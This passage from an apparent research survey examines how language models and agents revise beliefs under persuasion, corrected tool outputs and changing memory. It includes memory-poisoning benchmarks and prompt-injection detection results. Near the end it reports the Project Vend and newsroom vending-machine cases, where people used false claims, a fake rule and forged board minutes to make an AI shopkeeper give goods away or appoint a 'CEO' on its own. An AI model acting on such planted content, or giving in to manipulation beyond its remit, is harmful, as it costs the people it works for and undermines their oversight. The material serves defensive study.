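They acknowledge that they tested no frontier-scale models. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) includes somewhat stronger ones. It put nine models, including GPT-4o, through three turns of persuasion. On a set of difficult knowledge questions, GPT-4o resisted sustained misleading persuasion best of the nine, but kept its correct answer in only 27.32% of cases. It resisted better on questions about safety. Together with the results for GPT-5 above, this suggests that greater general ability has not removed the problem, though the tests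 differ too much to show a trend.

### Three failures that one score can hide

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* also tests persuasion towards the right answer, which changes what the experiment can reveal. Suppose half of the challenges a model receives correct a wrong answer, and the other half are lies about a right answer. A model that never changes its mind and a model that always gives in would both end up right half the time. A single accuracy score would rate them equally, even though lies would never change the first model's answers and would always change the second's.

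Wan and colleagues and Huang and colleagues measure the failure of accepting false inputs. Security tests less often measure the failure of refusing true ones, but it is easy to find. *DeltaLogic* gives a model a logic problem, makes a small change to the premises, and asks again. On a subset of 30 problems, Qwen3-1.7B answered 66.7% correctly at first and 46.7% after the change. In 60% of the cases where the correct answer had changed, it kept its old one. Qwen3-4B kept its old answer equally often, while Phi-4-mini-instruct did much better, answering 95% correctly at first and 85% after the change. The exact figures mean little because the models were small and the problems few.

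A model can also change beliefs unrelated to the input, as with the collateral damage in *AGM-Bench*. A test that covers only the disputed statement won't detect this.

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark that distinguishes several kinds of failure. In one of its two tasks, the model has a list of possible rules for triples of numbers, such as "the numbers ascend" or "the sum is greater than 10". At each turn, it sees a triple, learns whether the triple obeys the hidden rule, and must list every rule that still fits. In the other task, it must identify which faults in an electrical circuit fit a series of readings. A program can work out the correct list at every turn, so nobody has to judge what a reasonable model would believe.

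The benchmark counts three kinds of error. In a *failed stay*, the new evidence is redundant, but the model's list is wrong. In a *failed update*, a correction replaces an earlier piece of evidence, but the model doesn't produce the new correct list. In a *failed isolation*, adding irrelevant text makes the model get a list wrong that it otherwise gets right.

Corrections are difficult to handle because they may bring back rules that the earlier evidence had excluded. A model that only crossed out excluded rules could not restore them, just as an agent that uses conditioning could not. The model has to return to the evidence and work out again which rules fit it.

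The table shows the failure rates of Qwen3.5-9B on the number task.

| Version of the model | Failed stay | Failed update | Failed isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% |
| With instructions for tracking evidence | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| Trained on the number task | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% |
| Trained on the circuit task | 31.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% |

Xu and colleagues ran each item three times and counted it as a failure if any run failed. Their rates therefore overstate how often a user would see a failure in a single conversation. If every run had the same independent chance of failing, a rate of 47% would correspond to about 19% per run.

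The training rewarded the model for lists that overlapped with the correct one. It reduced all three kinds of failure together, so a model's beliefs can become more stable without becoming harder to revise. It also helped with irrelevant text, though the training examples contained none, and training on circuits partly carried over to numbers. Instructions alone did not help much.

Some newer models also make these mistakes. In a pilot with 135 examples of the number task and irrelevant text, GPT-5.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had error rates between 20.0% and 46.7%. However, the benchmark clearly labels its evidence and announces every correction, so it tests only whether a model can follow evidence it knows to be good. A model facing an adversary must also decide which evidence is good.

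### What would show a stored ordering

The pressure experiments show that models change their answers, but not whether those changes follow an ordering. A model could follow an ordering exactly and still change its mind every time somebody lied to it, because the success postulate requires it to accept new information. To detect an ordering, an experiment would have to ask the model beforehand what it would believe if it learned something else, then check whether its later revisions match those answers. Geng, Wan, Huang and their colleagues did not ask the models such questions in advance.

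*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) comes close to this test. It takes two rival hypotheses, c₁ and c₂, and a piece of evidence x. By Bayes' theorem, learning x should change the log-odds of c₁ against c₂ by

ln(P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)).

The experiment computes this expected change from the probability the model assigns to the evidence under each hypothesis. It computes the observed change from the probabilities the model assigns to the hypotheses with and without the evidence. Separate instances of the model supply each quantity, so no instance can copy its earlier answers. The score is the correlation between the expected and observed changes across ten categories of hypotheses, each with 20 pieces of evidence and three conversation histories.

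A high correlation would show that the model's response to new evidence fits its other probabilities in direction and relative size, but not that the changes are the right size. A model that always changed its log-odds by three times the correct amount would still have a perfect correlation.

Language models can get the size of a belief change badly wrong. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* compares Llama-3.1-70B's beliefs about an opponent's poker hand with exact calculations. Across 1,084 reported beliefs, the changes were three to six times too large and barely correlated with the correct ones (about 0.06). The model changed its beliefs by nearly the same amount whether the evidence was weak or strong. An agent using ranks would need a better way to determine how firmly to hold each belief.

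A model's current answer doesn't show how firmly it holds a belief. Suppose one observer has seen one head in two tosses of a coin and another has seen 50 heads in 100, and both began with no idea how biased the coin was. Both now give heads a probability of one half. If each sees another 16 tosses with 12 heads, the first observer's probability rises to 0.70 and the second's to only 0.53. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tests language models for this difference. It uses different kinds of evidence, such as a record of tosses, a summary of the counts or a report from a source, to bring a model to a probability, then adds 16 new outcomes and measures the model's next prediction.

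A fuller test would recover the ordering itself. For the purchasing agent's four worlds, it could run as follows:

1. In separate conversations, ask the model about each of the six pairs of worlds. If it learned that one of the two was actual, which would it be, or could it not say?
2. Check whether the six answers form a single ranking. There are 729 possible sets of answers and 75 orderings, so a model that answered at random would pass about one time in ten.
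3. Use the ranking to predict what the model will believe after other inputs, such as "at least one of p and q is false".
4. In new conversations, actually give the model those inputs from a source it has reason to trust, and compare its beliefs with the predictions.

The trusted source matters because a model may answer a hypothetical question one way, then doubt the speaker when someone actually makes the claim. A mismatch between the two responses would then show only that the model had rejected the claim.

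Even a perfect match would not prove that the model stores an ordering, because it might work out each answer afresh from its training and context. This makes no difference to predicting its behaviour, and the AGM theorem covers only behaviour.

An experimenter can find out how the ordering changes by repeating the six questions after the input ¬q. Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision leave the purchasing agent with different orderings at that point, so the answers would show which of the three the model behaves more like.

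The same questions would expose the competitor's two-message attack described earlier, which changes a conditional belief but not the agent's present beliefs. Ten basic statements give 523,776 pairs of worlds, too many to ask about routinely, so a developer would have to choose the few conditional beliefs that matter most, such as whether the agent would stop paying a supplier if the supplier's registry entry turned out to be wrong.

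## Experiments on agents with memory and tools

Developers turn a language model into an agent by letting it call tools, such as a search engine or a payment system, and often by giving it a memory that outlasts the conversation. A false claim stored in that memory can affect a decision weeks later, in a conversation where nobody repeats it.

### What takes the place of an ordering

In these experiments, an agent's beliefs after its next input depend on several parts of the agent, each of which resolves conflicts in its own way. The agents do not store a ranking of worlds.

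| Part | What it contains | What settles a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Messages and tool outputs in order of arrival | How the model interprets them when it reads them again |
| Summary | A shorter text that a model wrote from the log | Which version the summary kept |
| Retrieval index | Stored entries, each with a score for similarity to the current question | Which entries score high enough to reach the model |
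| Database | Values for attributes, such as a supplier's bank account | Often, which value is newest |
| Weights | What the model learned in training | How strongly training favoured one answer |

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that AGM becomes harder to apply when an agent's beliefs are spread over explicit memory, retrieved text, summaries and model parameters. These parts can also contradict each other. If a database lists a supplier as genuine but an old summary describes it as fraudulent, the agent's decision depends on which text reaches the model. *Operative Contexts* therefore distinguishes stored memory from the *operative context*, the information that guides the agent's behaviour, since a correction can be in memory without affecting a payment.

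Retrieval scores look most like an ordering, but they rank entries by similarity to a question, which is a poor guide to how plausible the entries are. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, cites a test by Shen and colleagues of five memory systems, none of which enforced every withdrawal of a record. Two returned both the withdrawn record and its replacement, and ranked the withdrawn record first. One of these did so only after the testers had overridden its default filter.

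### When the newest entry wins

Suppose the purchasing agent keeps a table with one row for the supplier's status and one for the registry's, and each new claim overwrites the old one in its row. This crude method gives the same beliefs as lexicographic revision if the agent starts with no opinions and every input concerns a single row. Lexicographic revision works back from the newest input and keeps each earlier one that is consistent with those it has already kept. Here, an older claim can conflict only with a newer one about the same row.

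The table therefore shares lexicographic revision's main strength, that one honest correction removes a lie completely, and its main weakness, that whoever writes last determines what the table says. It also avoids natural revision's fault in the red-bird example, because it still contains q after receiving p, then q, then ¬p.

The match fails when an input connects two rows. The table has no place for "at least one of p and q is false", so the agent must either ignore this claim or store it as a note that contradicts those rows. Overwriting also deletes the old value, so if the source of the newest value withdraws it, the table has no record of what the agent believed before.

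In a survey of memory systems, Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, distinguish three kinds of conflict that a newest-wins rule treats alike:

- A newer state replaces an older one, as when a supplier moves to a new address, which calls for update.
- A user points out that a stored entry was wrong all along, which calls for revision.
- Two entries seem to conflict but hold in different contexts, as when a firm approves a supplier for stationery and not for electronics. Neither entry should displace the other.

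Some of the systems in the survey mark an old value as inactive but keep the evidence for it, and others keep every version for the agent to look up.

More careful updating doesn't always help. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) built Nous, a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of an attribute and updates it by Bayes' rule. Singh compared this with a newest-wins rule on 385 questions about three long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark. A language model acting as judge marked 72.5% of answers correct under newest-wins and 69.6% under Bayesian updating, and the two scored almost the same on a stricter measure based on shared words. Ordinary conversations seldom contain conflicting claims from sources of different quality, so Bayesian updating had few chances to improve the answers.

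Singh then wrote sequences of claims that did conflict. Bayesian updating beat newest-wins on these only when it had information about the sources. When the memory treated every claim as equally reliable, Bayesian updating found the current value in 67.1% of cases and newest-wins in 73.5%. When each claim carried a reliability that reflected how trustworthy its source was, Bayesian updating reached 100%, against 74.3% for newest-wins.

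### Removing an input and recomputing

Twenty basic statements give 1,048,576 worlds, and a computer could store a strict ranking of them in about 2.4 megabytes. But 100 statements give about 1.27 × 10³⁰ worlds, far too many to list, and an agent that has worked for a few months may remember hundreds of claims. Nobody could supply such a ranking either.

A log of inputs is much smaller than a stored ordering of all the worlds, because it grows with the number of inputs instead of the number of worlds. Given a simple starting ordering and a revision rule, the log determines the current ordering, and the agent can compute only the part it needs.

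If each entry also records its source, the agent can delete a bad input and recompute its beliefs as if that input had never arrived. This can work where a correction fails. After the natural agent heard the lie ¬p and then the correction p, no true input could restore its original ordering, but it can recover that ordering by deleting ¬p from its log and replaying the rest. The agent can also undo the competitor's two-message attack on a conditional belief by deleting the two entries recorded under the competitor's name.

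Replay has limits, some of which arise only because the agent acts:

- Somebody must find out which entry was bad, and the record of its source must be right.
- The agent must also rebuild every summary and conclusion that drew on the entry.
- Later inputs may depend on the lie. If it led the agent to look up the wrong company, the log contains honest answers to the wrong questions and lacks the answers the agent would otherwise have obtained.
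- A language model may not draw the same conclusions twice. Chu found that outputs were not exactly reproducible even with random sampling switched off.
- Replay can't recall a payment.

*Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) describes MemState, a prototype that keeps the history of each field and checks a set of conditions before it commits a change. MemState runs on a standard graph database, but its designers had to build the histories and the links between entries from generic parts because no current database engine is designed for this work.

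### One corrupted tool output

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study listed for the ICML 2026 conference, examines how agents behave when nobody tells them that an input was bad. The researchers started from runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They replaced one tool output that the answer depended on with a corrupted version, then let the agent continue with tools that worked correctly. They produced 3,175 runs using three models and six kinds of corruption.

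The agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged. In 54.8% of all judged runs, they did so without acknowledging that any earlier evidence was wrong. The choice of model affected recovery most. GPT-4.1's recovery rate ranged from 94% to 98%, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's from 71% to 78%. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant outputs, but usually failed to notice outputs that were fluent and wrong.

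These conditions were mild because the agent encountered only one error and its tools were accurate afterwards. This resembles facing an adversary that lies once and is then corrected, except that the agent received no explicit denial of the error. A correct final answer is also weak evidence that the agent revised its belief, since it may have known the answer from training or found it in a later search without ever comparing it with the corrupted output.

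A silent recovery from a corrupted output does no harm in a single task, but if the agent has memory, the output may stay in the log without being marked false, and a summary or a later search can bring it back. A test that scores only final answers would count such a run as a success.

### Conclusions that outlive their evidence

Even when an agent retracts a claim, it may keep conclusions it drew from that claim. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a statement in a user's profile can stay active after the conversation that supported it is gone. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*. An agent stores that a user is free on Friday afternoon, concludes that a review at three o'clock is feasible, and plans to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight on Friday afternoon. This contradicts only the first entry, so an agent that corrects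 entries one at a time may still schedule the review.

Their system, StateGraph, handles a new observation in four steps.

1. A language model decides which stored entries the observation contradicts or updates.
2. The system looks for other entries that may depend on those, using cues such as a shared task, a recorded inference or the word "because".
3. For each possible link, the model considers whether the dependent entry would still hold if its premise failed and all other evidence stayed the same. If it would not, the link is *strict*. If the premise only adds support, the link is *weak*. If the premise makes no difference, the system drops the link.
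4. The system follows the strict links and invalidates each dependent entry that has no independent support left. It marks an entry as uncertain if only a weak link has failed.

Step 3 is a form of the Ramsey test because it establishes what the agent would believe if it learned that the premise was false. StateGraph therefore stores a few conditional beliefs directly, without storing the ordering that would generate all of the agent's conditional beliefs.

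Wang and colleagues wrote 50 test cases. In 40 of them, the observation affects more than the entry it contradicts. They scored each system by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if the system invalidates most of the conclusions it should and few others. These are the scores by number of inference steps from the changed fact.

| System | One step | Two steps | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
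| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 |
| CUPMem, reimplemented by the researchers | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 |
| Model that reads the full history | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 |
| Mem0 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 30.8 |
| Retrieval by similarity alone | 20.8 | 10.6 | 5.4 |

Similarity search scores low because it looks for entries that resemble the new observation, and a conclusion three steps away from a fact may share no vocabulary with that fact. Any agent that relies on similarity search can miss such conclusions.

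Marking every dependent entry as stale doesn't solve the problem either. When the researchers had StateGraph do this, it wrongly invalidated 25.0% of the entries that should have survived, up from 5.2%. An adversary could exploit such a rule by attacking one premise to remove many sound conclusions, including those with other support.

These results are early, with only 10 to 15 cases at each depth. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, ran no significance tests, and did not record how many times they ran each configuration. All the tests used one model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which both checked the links and judged whether other support survived, so an error at one stage may recur at the next. StateGraph recovered the links only moderately well, with an F1 of 61.7.

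### Repairing memory or reading the evidence again

Chu asks whether an agent should maintain conclusions in memory. The agent could instead keep the source documents and reread the current ones for each question, which amounts to replaying a log without the withdrawn entries.

The study used public records from intensive care units. An agent had to list a patient's medications using only pharmacy documents, one of which the record system later withdrew as misfiled or replaced with a new version. There was no adversary, and every document was authentic when it arrived. Chu compared re-reading with three kinds of memory, on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B:

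- *Cache* stores the facts extracted from each document and extracts them again when that document changes.
- *Rebuild* recomputes all facts and summaries after any change.
- *Local repair* recomputes only what depended on the changed document.

After a withdrawal, no method listed the withdrawn drug in any of 288 uses. Every method had removed the withdrawn document or everything derived from it before the agent answered, so, as Chu says, the result is a check that the software works and doesn't distinguish between the methods.

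Replacement was harder. For each of 13 patients, Chu doubled the strength of one drug in a new version of the order. The table shows how many patients the agent listed the new strength for, and for how many of those it also kept every other medication. It includes two control methods, one that deletes the old conclusions without recomputing them and one that leaves them in place.

| Method | New strength, Qwen | New strength, Mistral | Others kept too, Qwen | Others kept too, Mistral |
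|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | 13 | 13 | 9 | 10 |
| Local repair | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Rebuild | 8 | 9 | Not compared here | Not compared here |
| Delete only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave in place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the old conclusions stayed in place, both models listed the outdated strength for 8 of the 13 patients, which is the failure Wang and colleagues set out to prevent. But in all 18 cases where a model missed the new strength after rebuild or local repair, the text it received contained the correct value, so a better repair rule would not have helped.

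Re-reading may not be reliably better. In a follow-up with 19 other patients, agents again listed the new strength more often when they re-read, but none of the four main tests reached statistical significance. Chu also found no significant difference on the stricter measure for these two models.

On short records, local repair used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as re-reading over the whole process, because extracting facts and reading them back also uses tokens. The repair step alone used a fifth to a tenth as many tokens as a rebuild. With records of about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer tokens overall than re-reading everything after 2 to 14 uses. Part of this saving was spurious, because some extractions had stopped at a length limit and lost content. Re-reading only the permitted sources used the fewest tokens at every length.

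A purchasing agent that needs one supplier's file could therefore read the file each time, filtered by source, instead of relying on derived beliefs. It would still face the pressures within one conversation described earlier, because the model must weigh whatever passes the filter.

### A memory built on AGM

Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, applies the AGM postulates to a working memory system, Kumiho. The system stores each belief as an item with a chain of versions. To revise a belief, it adds a new version, links it to the old one with a "supersedes" label, and moves a pointer called a tag to the new version. Old versions never change, so an operator can undo a revision by moving the tag back. Other links record what each belief depends on, which the system can follow to find conclusions that may need rechecking.

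Park uses *belief bases*, which are finite lists of statements that do not include all their logical consequences, and a simple logic in which each statement links two things by a relation.

| Status | Postulates |
|---|---|
| Claimed, with proofs | Success, inclusion, vacuity, consistency, extensionality |
| Claimed, with proofs, from Sven Ove Hansson's theory of belief bases | Relevance and core-retainment |
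| Left open | Superexpansion and subexpansion |
| Rejected | Recovery, which says that removing a belief and adding it back restores everything lost |

Relevance and core-retainment allow an agent to drop a belief only if that belief contributed to the conflict with the input. This improves on the eight AGM postulates, which permit an agent to discard everything at each contradiction. If Kumiho stores p and q as separate entries and receives ¬q, it has to keep p.

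Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem that an agent behaves as if it had a stored ordering depends on both of the two open postulates. Without them, Kumiho's responses to different single inputs are not guaranteed to fit any one ordering.

The proofs also don't cover iterated revision. The seven claimed postulates all concern a single revision, and none is a Darwiche-Pearl postulate. Park ran 49 automated test scenarios, some with rapid sequences of revisions, and the system passed all of them, but the tests checked those sequences against the same seven postulates. As the purchasing agent's 13 possible orders showed, a rule can satisfy AGM at every step and still respond to a second input in several incompatible ways.

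The chain of versions records when the agent held each belief but not how plausible that belief was, so it cannot replace a plausibility ordering. If an attacker writes two false account numbers in a row and an operator moves the tag back one step, the agent adopts the first false number.

Kumiho also satisfies the success postulate, which formally guarantees that the agent will believe a false statement once it is accepted as a revision. Park reports that the system correctly declined to answer 97.5% of LoCoMo's "adversarial" questions, and attributes this to the absence of fabricated information in its memory. That explanation no longer applies if someone writes fabricated information to the memory.

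Finally, the guarantees cover the memory but not the language model that reads it. On LoCoMo-Plus, a harder version of the benchmark, Kumiho retrieved the relevant memory in 98.5% of 401 cases and gave a correct answer in 93.3%. The team that built the benchmark got a result in the mid-80s when it repeated the test. Park attributes 78% of the failures to the model inventing an answer after correct retrieval, a pattern similar to the misses in Chu's study.

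### How often false memories take hold

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily outsiders can plant false or harmful content in an agent's lasting memory. Its benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 attack cases in six classes and 2,997 harmless examples. The attacker controls only material that the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email, and cannot access the memory directly, impersonate the user or change the agent's instructions.

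The benchmark scores separately whether the agent writes the planted content to memory and whether that content affects what the agent does in a later session. Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B.

| Agent | Content written to memory | Later behaviour affected, if written |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.3% | 17.4% |
| HERMES | 66.7% | 64.7% |

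Multiplying the two rates within each class of attack and averaging over the classes gives an overall attack success rate of about 5% against OpenClaw and 43% against HERMES. Because both agents used the same model, the gap must come largely from how they handle memory. OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to run a search. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, which helps an agent on long tasks but also makes it more vulnerable to these attacks.

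Both agents compress long histories into summaries, and Dash and colleagues found that repeating a claim makes it more likely to remain in the summary. The summariser in effect applies an improvement rule, although no designer specified one.

The researchers tested four existing tools for detecting *prompt injection*, meaning instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The best tool caught 67.7% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless examples. It caught 84.4% of attacks that contained a recognisable command but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts, and adapting it to memory attacks did not improve its overall detection rate. A false fact can look exactly like a true one, so a filter that examines only the text has little basis for telling them apart. The researchers recommend recording where each memory entry came from and restricting what the agent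 may save.

The study used only one model, so these rates may not hold for others. Also, in several task types, the agent received the planted material as a labelled block of external data rather than through a real tool call.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) report higher rates in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, which tested five agent designs on four models. About 98% of planted items entered memory, and about 60% later became active. They note that current agents with long-term memory tend to retain every interaction, which probably explains much of the 98% rate. Using a stricter policy on what to save and checking entries on retrieval together greatly reduced the attack's success, with little loss of usefulness.

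An agent that logs every input with its source will store every lie it receives, and it needs those records to find and remove the lies. A high storage rate is therefore not in itself a failure of belief revision. The harm comes when the agent later treats a stored lie as something it knows.

### Capping trust by source

Singh tested whether provenance can stop a large number of false inputs from overturning a memory's beliefs. The tests used a synthetic setup, not a deployed system. Singh assigned the trust levels by hand and simulated the memory's beliefs directly.

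In the earlier tests, Nous had estimated each claim's reliability from its wording, with confident phrasing scoring higher than hedged phrasing. An attacker can choose the wording. When Singh phrased false claims with authority, the estimator gave them an average reliability of 0.96, against 0.25 for hedged versions. Singh therefore set the reliability of each input to

r = min(provenance, content),

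where *provenance* is the trust level of the channel and *content* is the estimate from the wording. Confident wording can no longer raise an input above its channel's level, though hedged wording can still lower it.

In the main experiment, four trusted inputs first established a true value. An attacker then used a channel with a trust level of 0.2 to send up to 50 inputs asserting a false value. The table shows how often the memory adopted the false value, with 400 trials per entry.

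| Rule | 1 false input | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest entry wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of stored entries | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Bayesian, trust from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bayesian, trust capped by provenance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Majority voting failed once the false inputs outnumbered the four true ones. When Singh gave the attacker's channel the same trust as the others, the attack also succeeded every time against the Bayesian memory, so the protection came from the provenance levels. The cap withstood any number of messages from channels with trust up to 0.5 but failed above about 0.55.

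That threshold fits the earlier log-odds arithmetic, but only for questions with two possible answers. If the question were which of ten bank accounts belongs to a supplier, 22 messages from a channel at 0.2 would outweigh four trusted inputs at 0.9.

When there are only two possible answers, a trust level below 0.5 makes the agent treat a message as evidence against what it asserts. At a trust level of 0.2, fifty false messages therefore strengthen the true belief, which helps to explain the row of zeros. But an attacker could exploit this by asserting the truth, since seven such messages would outweigh four trusted inputs at 0.9. Singh's attacks only assert the false value, so they don't test this weakness.

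The cap failed when the attacker's false content passed through a trusted tool. The attack succeeded 100% of the time when the tool's output received the tool's own high trust level, and 0% when the content kept the low trust level of its original source. Preserving that label through every tool is known as *taint tracking*. Singh simulates its effect but does not build it, and considers building it harder than the belief update. Summaries pose the same problem, because a model that condenses ten messages into one paragraph may not record which sentence came from whom.

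The cap also blocks true corrections. When Singh sent a reliable source's corrections through a channel with trust 0.3, average accuracy on the tests with conflicting claims fell from 100% to 54%. Accuracy fell to 21% where false claims were frequent and to 88% where conflicts were rare. Where a question had only two possible answers, some of this loss may have occurred because trust was set below neutral, which made a true correction count as evidence against itself.

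Singh repeated the main comparisons with a simple coding assistant that answered questions about one software project. A false claim from the web about the project's database changed the answer of an uncapped assistant that only stored and retrieved text, but not that of the assistant with capped trust. When the same claim came through a trusted tool, it also changed the capped assistant's answer unless the original label stayed attached. When the low-trust channel carried a true correction, the uncapped assistant answered correctly and the capped one did not.

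## Manipulated beliefs in deployed agents

Singh wrote the false claims in those tests and knew the right answers. A deployed agent hears from people with their own motives, and usually nobody records what it believed before and after hearing from them. The best-documented cases come from a small shop run by an AI agent and from links that companies wrote to influence other people's AI assistants.

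### Changed beliefs, followed instructions and changed goals

Suppose the purchasing agent pays a fraudulent supplier after reading an email. The email may have convinced the agent that the supplier is genuine. Or it may have contained an order to pay, which the agent carried out without forming any view of the supplier. Or a long correspondence may have left the agent trying to please suppliers at the firm's expense. The payment looks the same in all three cases, but each would require a different measure to prevent another one.

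| What happened | How the agent would behave elsewhere | What should prevent the next payment |
|---|---|---|
| Its belief changed | It would also recommend the supplier to a colleague who asked | Evidence that the supplier is a fraud |
| It followed an instruction | It might still describe the supplier as doubtful | A contrary order from someone with more authority |
| Its goal changed | It would also favour other suppliers | Restoring the goal, since news about this supplier may make no difference |

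The revision rules in earlier sections cover only the first row. They take statements as input, and an order such as "pay this invoice" is neither true nor false. Real messages often combine a claim with an order, as in "the auditor has approved this invoice, so pay it today". An operator could separate their effects by retracting the claim about the auditor, leaving the order in place, and seeing whether the agent still pays. None of the cases below includes a test like this.

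### The shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They named the agent Claudius and told it to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so the agent kept notes.

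The first account, Anthropic's *Project Vend*, appeared in June 2025 and covers about a month of trading by an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7. Employees talked the agent into many discounts and some free goods. One employee questioned whether a 25% employee discount made sense when 99% of the customers were employees. The agent called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. The agent may have lost the conclusion, or it may have kept it and given in to the next customer who asked.

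The case closest to a pure change of belief comes from CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests the company's models, says that a member of his team tricked the agent out of $200 by telling it that it had previously committed to a discount. This claim about the past needed no accompanying instruction, since a shopkeeper with an unchanged goal might well honour a promise it believed it had made. A complete record of the agent's messages would have shown whether it had made the promise. Graham does not say how long the agent believed the claim.

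Anthropic and Andon Labs responded to such tricks by adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up published in December, describes the results. By then the experiment used the newer models Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic observes that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model. The second agent's agreement therefore adds little evidence that a customer's claim is true.

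Another manipulation took place while staff were voting on a name for the new chief executive. An employee called Mihir had suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius, without evidence, that their entire part of the organisation had voted for this name, and Claudius believed this. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive of the business. The project's overseers had to take back control and give the post to Seymour Cash.

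The lie was only about a vote count. Claudius seems to have made the second, more serious mistake on its own, when it confused choosing a name for the chief executive with choosing the chief executive. Correcting the count might therefore not have fixed that mistake.

True remarks could change the agents' plans just as easily. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead. Another member of staff then told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts, and Seymour Cash cancelled the deal. If the agents had ignored every unsupported claim from staff, they would have rejected the false vote count, but they would also have missed this warning. An agent could have looked up the law on the web, but it would have needed a trustworthy record of the ballots to check the vote.

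Anthropic added no new defences against manipulation for this second phase. It suspects that many of the failures occurred because the model was trained to be helpful and so made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the agent may sometimes have agreed to requests it knew were unwise, and in those cases a better rule for revising its beliefs would not have helped.

### A forged board meeting

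In mid-November 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* agreed to let the same kind of agent run a vending machine in its newsroom. Anthropic wanted to test the agent in an adversarial setting that the company did not control. Joanna Stern, the reporter who stocked the machine, describes the three-week trial in her *Journal* article *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025).

The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7 and started with $1,000. While only a handful of people could message it, it ruled out buying a PlayStation 5 under any conditions and declined to stock cigarettes. The newspaper then opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists.

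One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages trying to convince the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, in the basement of Moscow State University. The agent eventually announced that everything would be free for two hours. But it advertised the event as an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" and an experiment in supply and demand, so it may not have believed it was Soviet. It may have been playing a part in Long's story, or the conversation may have weakened its commitment to making a profit.

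The giveaway was supposed to last a day. Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, then told the agent that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The rule was fake, but the agent set every price to zero. Barry's message combined a false claim with an order. The order probably explains much of the agent's response, because giving away snacks would not obviously remedy a breach of confidentiality.

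Around the same time, the agent approved the purchase of a PlayStation, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newsroom returned the PlayStation. A human also had to approve purchases in this version, so the agent could not have caused these losses alone.

After a week, Anthropic and Andon Labs introduced a second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash as chief executive. Seymour Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius again refused price cuts and special requests. We cannot infer from this that the first agent had held a false belief until then, because a price of zero stays in a checkout system until somebody changes it, even if the agent that set it no longer has a reason for it.

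Long returned with two forged documents. One presented the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" among the newspaper's employees. The other was board minutes in which people from the Slack channel, acting as the board, suspended Seymour Cash's authority to approve decisions and halted all for-profit vending.

Claudius at first recognized the deception, telling Seymour Cash that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and that this looked like an attempt to usurp the chief executive's authority. Seymour Cash replied that Long must get one of four named people to confirm the meeting on the record, and that Claudius should follow no directives until a board member had done so. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour Cash accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

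The check Seymour Cash demanded was weak even before the agents abandoned it. The four people seem to have been members of the supposed board, so the check may have relied on people named in the forgery to confirm it. One was called Rob, presumably the Rob Barry who had invented the earlier rule. A reliable check would have gone through a channel the journalists did not control, such as a message to Andon Labs.

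The forged documents also show how a false belief can redirect an agent without changing its deepest goal. If an agent aims to do whatever the business's owners want, a document that misstates their wishes will change what it works towards. It may then stop seeking a profit while remaining just as loyal to the owners.

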